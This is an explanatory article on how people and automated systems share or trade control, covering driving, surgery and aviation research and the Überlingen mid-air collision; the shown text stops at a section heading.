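# Sharing Control Between People and Automated Systems: Transparency and Commercial Secrecy

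## Ways of dividing control between people and machines

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people and automated systems divide the work of deciding and acting. Much of the early research concerned cockpits and industrial control rooms, and the field now also covers cars, operating theatres and hospital wards. It centres on the operator, the person who supervises or steers an automated system while it works, such as a pilot, process controller, driver or clinician. Two other parties are usually involved. The developer, such as an aircraft manufacturer, makes the system and knows its inner workings. The deployer, such as an airline, uses the system and employs the operators. Some organisations are both developer and deployer.

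Engineers can let a machine run without human control where its surroundings are predictable and its failures tolerable, as on a conveyor belt. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that work in less predictable settings still needs some form of human control. People and machines can split that work in different ways, which are easiest to see on a single task.

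### Following another car, four ways

In manual driving, for example, the driver keeps a safe distance behind the car in front by watching the gap and working the pedals, and no automated system affects the speed.

A car can have a sensor that measures the gap to the car ahead and a motor that pushes the gas pedal back against the driver's foot as the gap closes. The driver can yield or press through the force, and the car still responds to the pedal's position. This is shared control, in which a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time. This type is haptic, meaning by touch, because both push on one physical control and each meets the other's force.

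If the same sensor is connected to adaptive cruise control instead, the car works its own throttle and brakes. The driver takes their foot off the pedal, sets the following distance with a button and watches the road. This is traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns doing the same task. Handing the task back matters because cruise control has limits that vary with conditions. Bad weather degrades the tracking, and in a sharp bend or on a roundabout the sensor can suddenly lose the car ahead. Abbink and colleagues describe a trial in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis–Saint Paul. Drivers had to brake for themselves whenever they needed a deceleration above 2.5 metres per second squared, and had to switch the system off and on again each time their speed fell below 40 miles per hour.

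Under full automation, the car would keep its distance in all conditions, and nobody on board would need to be ready to take over.

A single car can combine these arrangements, since steering and speed are separate inputs. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give the example of a driver with a force-feedback steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, who shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. If the pedal that pushes back replaced the cruise control, the driver would share control of both. Trading can also happen without the driver's consent, as when emergency braking starts by itself because a crash is close.

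### What counts as shared control

The distinction between sharing and trading control goes back to underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) based it on timing alone. The person and the computer share control when both are in control at the same time, and trade control when they take turns. A computer that shares control can make the operator's work easier or extend what the operator can do. A computer that trades control can serve as a backup or replace the operator entirely.

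Many systems would pass a test based on timing alone. In a 2018 paper, Abbink and colleagues proposed a narrower test. The person and machine must be "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle", and either must be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. A perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result. "Congruently" means, roughly, that both are in the loop together.

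Several familiar kinds of assistance fail this test. A lane-departure warning senses the road but never acts on the wheel, so only the driver steers. Software that advises on a decision also fails the test, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. Stability augmentation fails for another reason. Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, and a computer makes corrections too rapid for any pilot. If the computer fails, the aircraft cannot fly, as de Winter and colleagues point out. The pilot and computer work at the same time, but on different tasks. The boundary is not perfectly clear, since the definition admits exoskeletons and intelligent wheelchairs, and some of their users presumably could not do the task alone under any circumstances.

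Robots for orthopaedic surgery differ in whether the surgeon or the robot moves the cutting tool. With ROBODOC, a robot for joint replacement, the surgeon chooses the implant and its position from scans. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon monitors it and can abort. With the RIO robotic arm, the surgeon guides the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned region.

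Abbink and colleagues also count sharing plans and decisions as shared control, so it need not involve the hands. In their example, a person steers a wheelchair through a brain–machine interface, and the person and the chair both contribute to the decision to turn at the next suitable place. The chair must then signal the turn early enough for the person to overrule it.

Many writers use the term more loosely. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* notes that the 1978 definition never became standard, and de Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists apply the label to any arrangement where the automation is imperfect and the person has a vital role. Much of what they describe is really trading control. Still, any useful definition includes decisions that a person and a machine reach together, such as when a doctor weighs a program's diagnosis against their own. The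 narrow definition is useful mainly as a reminder that results about a steering wheel that pushes back may not apply to software that provides a recommendation.

### The ladder of automation and its critics

Sheridan and Verplank also left the field a scale of ten levels of automation. In the shortened form that later writers usually give, it runs as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
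2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program settles whether to inform the person.
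10. The computer selects and acts alone, and the person has no part.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000. A single number for a whole system covers several different kinds of work, so they split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, a bedside monitor might collect a patient's readings and combine them into a risk score, but leave the treatment to the doctor. It is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly automated in the last two.

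Dividing automation into stages gives a finer description, but each stage still has a scale on which more automation means less human control. The gas pedal that pushes back has no obvious place on such a scale, because its automation works continuously while the driver keeps full authority over the speed. The scales also show who decides and who is informed, but not what the person and the machine need from each other, which can differ completely between two systems at the same level. Adaptive cruise control, for example, relies on the driver to notice when rain has degraded the sensor, and the driver relies on the car to signal when it is nearing a limit.

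In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more practical objection. They doubt that the levels predict how people perform in complex workplaces or give designers much useful guidance. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale is a handy shorthand for who has the final say, but it does little to explain what happens to the operator when a designer chooses a higher level. A paper from 1983 explains this much better.

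### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Bainbridge reasoned that a designer who sees operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them every task that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of duties, often with little support for doing them. Most of these duties involve monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

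Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new output level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring the system, the experienced operator may have become a novice. Operators are also usually asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily recall what they use often and don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

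Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in quickly at an automated plant doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

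Bainbridge thought a more serious difficulty was that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen. Managers install the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person can, so the operator can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is hard to see why human judgement that was not good enough to make the decisions should be good enough to accept or reject them.

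Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault will hide it until nobody can recover the process. If the operator has to monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this makes it less technically efficient. Operators need regular practice controlling the process by hand, or on a simulator if that isn't possible. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

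The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, and some of its claims have better support than others. Its claim about the limits of vigilance rested on laboratory work. Its claim that skills fade is plausible and widely believed, but almost forty years later de Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence for it in automated work. This is probably because a proper test would require one group of operators to give up their automation for a long time. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea of irony from automation to the discipline of human factors itself and its standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation.

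### Six pitfalls

De Winter and colleagues group the problems that researchers have reported into six pitfalls, all of which they associate with traded control. They disagree among themselves about whether shared control would solve these problems in cars.

- Lost situation awareness or mode awareness: the operator stops following what is going on outside, or loses track of which function of the automation is active and what it will therefore do. The opposite can happen too, when motivated drivers use the attention that automation frees to watch the road.
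- Deskilling: manual skill decays for want of practice. In a 1958 experiment, people who returned after one or two years to the task of keeping a model plane level did worse for about fifteen minutes and then recovered.
- Unbalanced workload: the operator has too little to do for long stretches, then far too much when the automation fails and the alarms arrive by the dozen.
- Behavioural adaptation: people spend the added safety on something else. Ships with radar sailed faster, and drivers in a simulator sped up when they had adaptive cruise control.
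- Misuse: Parasuraman and Riley gave this name in 1997 to over-reliance, which means following or trusting the automation when it is wrong.
- Disuse: the operator leaves useful automation switched off or ignores it, often after too many false alarms. Designers cannot simply tune these away, because a warning that waits until it is nearly certain may leave no time to react.

Misuse and disuse are opposite errors, so telling operators to trust the machine more or less will tend to reduce one and increase the other. Operators need a way to judge whether each output deserves trust, and that depends on what they can find out about the machine.

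### Three audiences for transparency

Operator transparency is the extent to which a system shows its operator what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how certain its output is. Other people want this information too, but the operator needs it during the work, sometimes within seconds, and in a form that a busy person can absorb.

A regulator who approves a system or investigates an accident involving it needs design documents, test results and records of failures, and may have months to read them. Members of the public, including passengers, patients and bystanders, have an interest in knowing whether such a system is in use around them, how safe it has been and who is responsible for any harm it causes.

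Information that is useful to one audience may not be useful to another. A good cockpit display may be of little use to an accident investigator, and thousands of pages of test records would be useless to a pilot in a descent. A developer can also show a regulator, in confidence, material that it refuses to publish. It usually refuses on the ground that the material is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer might make that claim about an algorithm, training data or a list of known faults, which can leave the deployer and the operators who work with the system every day without that information.

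## The case for acting together

Abbink, who argued for shared control in the debate that de Winter and colleagues published in 2022, blames traded control for all six pitfalls and thinks the same automation could work without traded control. Drivers who never hand over the steering don't have to take it back. As long as drivers are responsible when the automation fails and must be ready to step in at any moment, he thinks they should keep their hands on the wheel and steer together with the machine.

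### Responsibility without the means to act

The argument depends on how long cars will go on needing drivers. Abbink accepts that cars can drive themselves on some roads in good conditions, but he doesn't think this shows they can do so everywhere. An aircraft took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, yet airliners still carry two pilots. De Winter replies that Waymo already runs cars with no steering wheel. Most cars that people can buy, however, still need a driver. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) puts most commercial systems at a level where the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the driving.

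People should have to answer for a failure only if they had a realistic chance of preventing it. The pitfalls of traded control reduce that chance, so Abbink calls it moral scapegoating to leave the driver legally responsible. The public also seems willing to blame the driver. Abbink cites a 2022 study in which Beckers and colleagues asked people to assign blame for a crash that followed a sudden automation failure, but that an attentive driver could in principle have prevented. Respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

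Airlines have used traded control for decades, which looks like a strong counterexample. Abbink answers that airlines select their pilots, train them at length and pair them, with checklists and air traffic control to help. Pilots also usually have far more time to react than drivers. Most drivers have had little training, and in traffic the automation will reach its limits more often and with less warning.

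A car can be automated without traded control, because the same sensors and software that would steer it can push on the steering wheel instead. The driver then feels what the system is doing, can correct it without switching it off, and keeps practising steering. The drawback is that drivers can't let go of the wheel and read their messages. Abbink replies that they shouldn't do so under traded control either, at least while they are responsible for supervising the automation.

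He makes two exceptions to his case for shared control. He sees little danger of the usual pitfalls with emergency braking, because it acts only when a crash is less than about a second away and drivers don't rely on it to keep their distance. He also thinks traded control is best once a manufacturer will accept responsibility while its system is driving. His case for shared control therefore depends on who is responsible for a failure, and a change in liability could remove it even if the technology stayed the same.

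The weak point of this argument is the assumption that keeping drivers' hands busy keeps them attentive. Petermeijer, the debate's third author, finds this plausible but says there is little evidence for it. He suggests that drivers who have used such a system for a long time may keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

### How two partners hold one wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel the driver is holding, and the wheel stays mechanically connected to the road wheels. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, describe how this makes the steering wheel a display as well as a control. The driver feels the automation's action through it and can override that action or go along with it.

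A simple way to picture this is to treat each partner as a spring that pulls the wheel towards a preferred angle. The stiffness of the spring is the torque, or turning force, that it produces for each degree between that angle and the wheel's actual position. Suppose the automation has a target of 10 degrees and a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres (Nm) per degree. The driver wants to go straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and holds the wheel with a stiffness of 0.4. The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

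wheel angle = (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 2 degrees

At that angle the steering wheel is 8 degrees short of the automation's target, so the automation applies a torque of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 Nm. The driver feels this torque and resists it with an equal one. If the driver relaxes, the wheel turns toward the automation's target.

| Driver's stiffness (Nm per degree) | Wheel settles at | Torque the driver feels |
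|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (very firm grip) | 0.5 degrees | 0.95 Nm |
| 0.4 | 2 degrees | 0.8 Nm |
| 0.05 | 6.7 degrees | 0.33 Nm |
| 0 (hands off) | 10 degrees | none |

By loosening their grip, the driver has shifted control authority, meaning each partner's share of influence over the result, most of the way to the automated system without pressing a button. The driver can take it back by tightening their grip. The example leaves out the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, which would pull all these angles closer to zero.

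The designer chooses the automation's stiffness, which affects how easily the driver can override it. In the example, a driver who holds the wheel straight never has to resist more than 1 Nm. If the designer raises the stiffness to 0.4, the wheel in the second row settles at 5 degrees and the driver must apply 2 Nm to keep it there. Stiffer guidance helps a driver who has drifted off, but makes the automation's mistakes harder to correct.

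The spring model also suggests what happens in a silent failure, when the automation fails without warning the operator. If the motor goes limp, the automation's stiffness drops to zero and the wheel moves to the angle the driver was already aiming for. The driver doesn't have to notice the fault, find the controls and work out which way the road goes. This only works if the driver was aiming for a particular angle. A driver who was just resting their hands on the moving wheel is in much the same position as one who had handed the steering over.

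Drivers can't always feel through the wheel what the automation is doing. When the driver and the automation are steering toward the same angle, neither pushes against the other and the driver may feel nothing. De Winter points out that a driver who follows the intended path closely can't tell from the wheel whether the system is switched on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which he treats as haptic shared control, has status lights for this reason, along with warnings to keep hands on the wheel.

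### When the average hits the obstacle

The operator's control doesn't always have a physical link to the thing it steers. A surgeon may move a handle while a robot moves an instrument, and a joystick may send its signals through a computer. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012) separate this decoupled kind of shared control from the haptic kind. It usually works by input blending, in which software takes a weighted average of two commands:

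u = (1 − a) · human + a · machine

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle or robot, and a is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.2, a human command of 0 degrees and a machine command of 10 degrees give 2 degrees, as they did with the steering wheel. The steering wheel performs the same calculation, with a equal to the automation's stiffness divided by the total stiffness. That share was 0.2 at first and rose to about 0.67 when the driver relaxed.

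The important difference is who sets the share of control. At the steering wheel, the driver changes it from moment to moment through muscle effort and feels any disagreement as a force. With input blending, software sets the share. The operator can hold the joystick at 0 while the vehicle turns by 2 degrees, and the joystick gives no indication of why unless the designer adds feedback.

Averaging can also turn two good decisions into a bad one. Suppose a car must steer at least 5 degrees to either side to avoid an obstacle straight ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the automation steers 10 degrees right. Either action alone would be safe, but with equal shares the average is 0 degrees and the car hits the obstacle. Small changes to the weighting don't help, because the car steers less than 5 degrees whenever the driver's share is between 0.25 and 0.75.

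Averaging the driver's and the system's commands works when everything between them is also acceptable, as it usually is when a car is slightly off the centre of its lane. It fails when the car must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, or when it must either overtake or stay behind. Haptic shared control has the same problem, because a driver and a system steering in opposite directions with equal stiffness would also point the car at the obstacle. The driver would at least feel a strong opposing torque as it happened and could push harder, if there was time.

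### Settling a disagreement

Software can try to prevent disagreement by inferring the driver's intention from their behaviour and planning a path on the same side of the obstacle. It can also learn from the driver's corrections. In work by Scholtens and colleagues that Abbink cites, the system treats the driver's push against the wheel as evidence that its planned path was wrong, and can update the path to suit. De Winter objects that no prediction of human intentions will ever be perfect, so some conflict is inevitable. He gives the example of software that starts to overtake while the driver means to stay in lane, so that the two push against each other.

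Traded control causes a similar annoyance. Petermeijer and colleagues compared it with haptic shared control on a test track in 2022, using the same algorithm to guide a car closely past a parked one. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off when they took over, and then steered by hand. Under haptic shared control, they could correct the path while the system stayed on, but had to push against it. The drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer expects that either experience could lead people to switch the system off.

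Where conflict remains, the system needs arbitration, a rule for how much each partner's command counts as conditions change. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the rule matters. Eight people steered a 4-millimetre magnetic robot through a printed model of branching blood vessels, using one hand controller for each of two magnets. They steered under four kinds of control: fully manual, a fixed machine share of 0.5, a switching rule and an adaptive rule. The switching rule gave the machine a share of 0.7 until the robot was within 5 millimetres of its goal, then gave the operator full control. The adaptive rule used a neural network to set the machine's share separately for each hand, up to 0.9, based on camera images, the distance to the vessel walls and the force of the operator's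 grip.

| | By hand | Fixed blend | Switching | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall contacts per trial | 2.24 | 1.92 | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 22.5 | 21.6 | 19.4 | 13.7 |
| Smoothness (0 to 1, higher is smoother) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The fixed blend was barely better than no help, and the switching rule produced the jerkiest movement of the four. The adaptive rule did best on every measure, including how demanding people found the task. This is good evidence that the value of sharing control depends heavily on the arbitration, but much weaker evidence about inferring intentions. The operator and the path planner were both given the target in advance, so their preferred routes were unlikely to differ much. Wang and colleagues also trained the network partly on recordings of the same routes that the participants then steered.

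### When the limits move with the fault

An arbitration rule relies on measures such as the operator's workload or apparent trust in the system. The software usually estimates these while the assistance is running, and the assistance affects them. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) showed how this influence can defeat a rule meant to restrain a faulty assistant.

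Two researchers considered a rule that permits assistance only while the pilot's workload stays between an upper and a lower limit. They measured workload as the square of the pilot's control command plus the square of the command's rate of change. The limits have to change during a flight because some phases demand more work than others. In an earlier method by the same researchers, the software calculated the limits from the actual flight, including the effects of the assistance. If the assistance slowly goes wrong, it disturbs the flight and thereby shifts the limits, so the rule continues to permit the faulty assistance.

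To fix this, they take the workload limits from a simulated copy of the pilot and aircraft doing the same task without help, so the assistance can't affect the limits. A further limit stops the real flight from straying too far from the simulated one. At each moment, a filter passes on the permitted command closest to the one the assistance requested. Zero assistance always satisfies the limits, so the filter always has a safe option.

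Uzun and Yildiz tried this in a simulation of an F-16 whose pilot has to follow a changing pitch angle. They made the assistance drift steadily, freeze at one value, push against the pilot, or respond 35 times too strongly. Without the filter, these faults increased the tracking error by 8% to 77% compared with unaided flight. With the filter, the largest increase was 11%, and the assistance that responded 35 times too strongly reduced the error by 13%.

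The filter removed more than half the benefit of healthy assistance, which cut the tracking error by 30% without the filter and by only 13% with it. The experiment also used an equation in place of a human pilot. Its strength of response and time constants were fixed, whereas a real pilot would probably fly differently once the controls started misbehaving. The filter also needs the pitch angle the pilot is trying to follow. Researchers can supply this in a simulation, but in a car or a hospital the system would again have to guess the operator's intention. The vulnerability seems to apply more widely than the filter does, since any rule that evaluates assistance by its effect on the operator could drift in the same way.

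### Experiments on lane keeping and silent failure

Much of the early evidence for haptic shared control came from driving simulators. *Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012) compared three ways of steering along a road with mild curves: the driver alone, the driver with guiding forces on the wheel, and the same guiding forces with the driver's hands off. The car's largest sideways deviation was smaller when the driver and the guidance steered together than when either steered alone, although the guidance alone did keep the car on the road. In the debate, Abbink presents this as a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

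That description is a little generous, because the hands-off condition was a weak test of what automation can do alone. The guiding forces were small, since they were meant to help someone who was already steering. De Winter notes that in the same experiment, guidance too strong for drivers to override easily also did better than manual steering. He takes this to suggest that the human adds little to lane keeping. The comparison also left out traded control. For Abbink this isn't a serious loss, because he regards modest gains in routine driving as a side benefit and wants drivers to stay involved so that they can catch the automation's errors.

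In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) tested that purpose in a simulator. A sensor failed silently just before a curve, leaving the driver to steer by hand. According to de Winter and colleagues, the participants who had been sharing the steering through haptic forces kept the car in its lane, while every participant who had been letting the automation drive went off the road.

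De Winter doesn't dispute the result, but he thinks the scenario proves little. It requires drivers who misunderstand the system's limits and their own duties, and a complete loss of sensing at the worst possible moment. He argues that this combination is rare on real roads, and that when such crashes do occur, investigators study them and engineers remove the cause, much as they do in aviation. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate how many crashes shared control would prevent. It is a weaker objection to Abbink's argument, which concerns what a responsible driver can still do once the automation has failed. How much weight the experiment deserves depends on how often silent failures happen, which a simulator can't measure.

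The 2026 experiment by George and colleagues at Delft removes some of the conditions de Winter complained about. The researchers told the 24 drivers that the automation might misjudge objects and that they would have to intervene, and gave them practice with both arrangements. The sensing failure was also only partial, as the system missed one motorcyclist but otherwise followed its route.

Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road, so the drivers controlled only the steering. They repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane, where other vehicles were coming towards them. After one manual run, each driver did four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver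 applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second. In every automated run, the programmed path would have taken the car into the side of a motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, a large difference of 1.33 standard deviations. They also kept a greater minimum time to collision (the time left before impact if both vehicles carried on as they were), though this difference was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations. Peak steering force was also lower. Steering conflict, measured from the torques that driver and automation applied against each other, didn't differ between the two arrangements. The researchers had expected sharing to reduce it by making the interaction smoother.

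The time-to-collision result is smaller than the reaction-time result but probably more trustworthy. George and colleagues calculated time to collision the same way for both arrangements, but they detected the driver's reaction differently in each. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque started to conflict with the automation's, and under traded control it began when authority passed to the driver. Some of the large difference in reaction time may come from these different detection methods.

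The sample limits the findings further. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the university's student and research community, and many had little experience of automated cars. They met a failure in every automated run, so they had far more reason to stay alert than someone on an ordinary commute. George and colleagues also deliberately kept both controllers simple. The shared version didn't adapt its path to the driver, and the traded version had no sounds or requests to take over. A request to take over wouldn't have helped with the motorcyclist, because the system hadn't detected a problem, but a better traded system might have made other parts of the drive less abrupt. The researchers describe the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation.

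That method tries to measure meaningful human control, an ethical principle with two conditions. An automated system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and responsibility for what it does should be traceable to at least one person. After each automated run, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether they and the car understood each other, and whether they felt responsible. The researchers then checked whether the ratings matched what had happened at the wheel.

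The data supported only one of 15 predicted links between drivers' ratings and their behaviour: drivers felt less understood by the car when there was more conflict in the steering. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. Ratings of control, cooperation, safety and trust were higher for shared control, but George and colleagues treat those comparisons as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. The car followed a recorded path whatever the driver did, so a well-tuned steering wheel can apparently make people feel understood by a system that takes no account of them. A driver's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that they have it.

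Drivers felt highly responsible under both arrangements, with no clear difference between the two. The researchers had reminded them that they were responsible, and that seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, even though the automation steered them towards a motorcycle on every run.

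## The case for giving the task to one or the other

De Winter, who argued against shared control in the Delft debate, would rather take the driver out of the loop than find better ways to keep the driver in it. He builds on a 1995 paper by Sheridan, *Human Centred Automation: Oxymoron or Common Sense?* Sheridan had helped define sharing and trading seventeen years earlier, but he doubted that keeping a person in the loop was always wise, because people can be slow and unreliable. He noted that operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants have to keep their hands off the controls in critical situations. He also asked whether a system can become more human-centred only by becoming less automatic.

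A person who can correct a machine's mistakes can also disrupt its correct actions, so sharing control is worthwhile only if people help more often than they interfere. De Winter thinks that drivers mostly interfere. He adds that it can be unclear who is supposed to act when the driver and the system disagree over steering, or when the driver doesn't know whether the system is on.

### Small gains and higher speeds

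The evidence on routine driving that de Winter and colleagues cite comes mostly from simulators. In a 2017 experiment by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when they steered by hand and 7.4 centimetres when the wheel guided them. A 2015 experiment on a wider road found a larger effect, with 23 centimetres by hand and 14 or 16 centimetres with guidance, depending on the type. In a 2008 study, force feedback on the gas pedal did not help drivers keep a steadier time gap to the car in front. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.48 seconds in manual driving and 0.49 to 0.55 seconds with feedback.

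De Winter calls these gains "modest", which slightly understates them on the wider road, where guidance cut the deviation by 30% or more. He has better support for his claim that researchers found the gains in tasks that machines already do better than people. Adaptive cruise control keeps an almost constant gap. In vehicle tests in 1998, an automatic controller that followed magnets buried in the road kept to its lane more accurately than a human driver did. A designer who only wanted accuracy could leave the driver out. Abbink, however, wants to keep drivers involved so that they can catch errors, and none of these figures measure how well they do that.

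The drivers in Melman's experiment also went faster with guidance, averaging 113.3 km/h against 105.7 km/h without it. A car at the higher speed has about 15% more energy to lose in a crash, which could easily cancel the benefit of 13 millimetres. When Melman and colleagues tried guidance that faded above a threshold speed, the drivers no longer sped up. This suggests that the problem lay in guidance that stayed equally strong at any speed, and that sharing control doesn't have to make people drive faster. But fading withdraws the help at speeds where a mistake does the most damage. De Winter would rather fit a system that limits the car's speed, which is traded control and makes speeding impossible.

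De Winter also doubts that guided drivers keep their skills. Research on learning movements has found that physical guidance doesn't help people learn and may hinder them. He suggests that drivers who switch between cars with different steering forces could end up worse than drivers who hand the steering over. He calls the opposite view speculative, but has no long-term study of drivers to support his own.

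A more practical worry is that drivers may find shared control uncomfortable and switch it off, losing any benefit from it. Kidd and colleagues found in 2017 that drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance, which pushes on the wheel, less than they trusted adaptive cruise control, and discomfort was one of the explanations.

### Emergency steering

De Winter's best experimental evidence concerns emergencies. In a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, a car had to steer around a pedestrian. Under traded control, the system disconnected the steering wheel and steered alone. Under haptic shared control, it pushed on the wheel either strongly or weakly, and the driver still had to steer. The researchers also tested faulty automation that either did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic.

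Shared control led to collisions even when the automation was right, because some drivers steered badly. It also led to fewer collisions than traded control when the automation was wrong. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how often the automation is wrong:

collisions per 1,000 emergencies = 1,000 × [(1 − f) × c + f × w]

Here f is the share of emergencies in which the automation steers into traffic, c is the collision rate when it steers correctly, and w is the collision rate when it steers wrongly. De Winter assumes that f is 1% and gets these totals from the experiment's results:

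| Arrangement | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Strong guidance, shared | 55 |
| Weak guidance, shared | 228 |

For automation alone, c is 0 and w is 1, which gives the 10 collisions. The other totals imply that, when the automation was steering correctly, drivers with weak guidance crashed in more than a fifth of emergencies and drivers with strong guidance in about one in twenty.

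De Winter adds that automation alone would still do better if it steered into traffic in 25% of emergencies, causing 250 collisions per 1,000. If that is true of strong guidance as well, the same arithmetic implies that drivers who nominally shared control failed to overcome the faulty steering in more than four-fifths of cases. Guidance this strong provides little of the protection that Abbink wants from sharing, but weak guidance loses most of the machine's skill.

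The calculation covers only real emergencies, but a system that can disconnect the wheel and swerve might also do so on an empty road. Drivers spend far more time in ordinary traffic than in emergencies, so even rare false alarms could matter. The reliability figures are de Winter's assumptions, not measurements of any real car. In a related study, the wheel stayed connected during automatic emergency steering, and people were often unwilling to let go of it.

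### Two instructions over Überlingen

An aviation accident clearly shows the danger of divided authority, although it did not involve shared steering. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the accident from flight recorders, radio traffic and radar.

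One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, so the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate these instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

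| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend | |
| 34 | | Starts to descend | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | | Reports its TCAS descent by radio | Doesn't take in the report |
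| 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb command, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

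Either the controller or TCAS could have prevented the collision alone. The BFU found that the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the aircraft also wouldn't have collided if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories.

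The controller couldn't see the TCAS advisories. The radar screen couldn't have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision, and by then the controller had turned to another aircraft on a second screen. A call from that aircraft overlapped the Boeing crew's report. TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew went the wrong way, but one of the conditions was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together, and TCAS never issued a reversal.

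Other defences had already failed that night. A second controller had gone to rest, as management had allowed for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger and called Zurich eleven times, couldn't get through. Any one of these defences might have kept the crews from having to choose between two instructions. But a last-resort system is meant for times when the other defences have failed, so its users need to know in advance which instruction to follow.

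### Which instruction comes first

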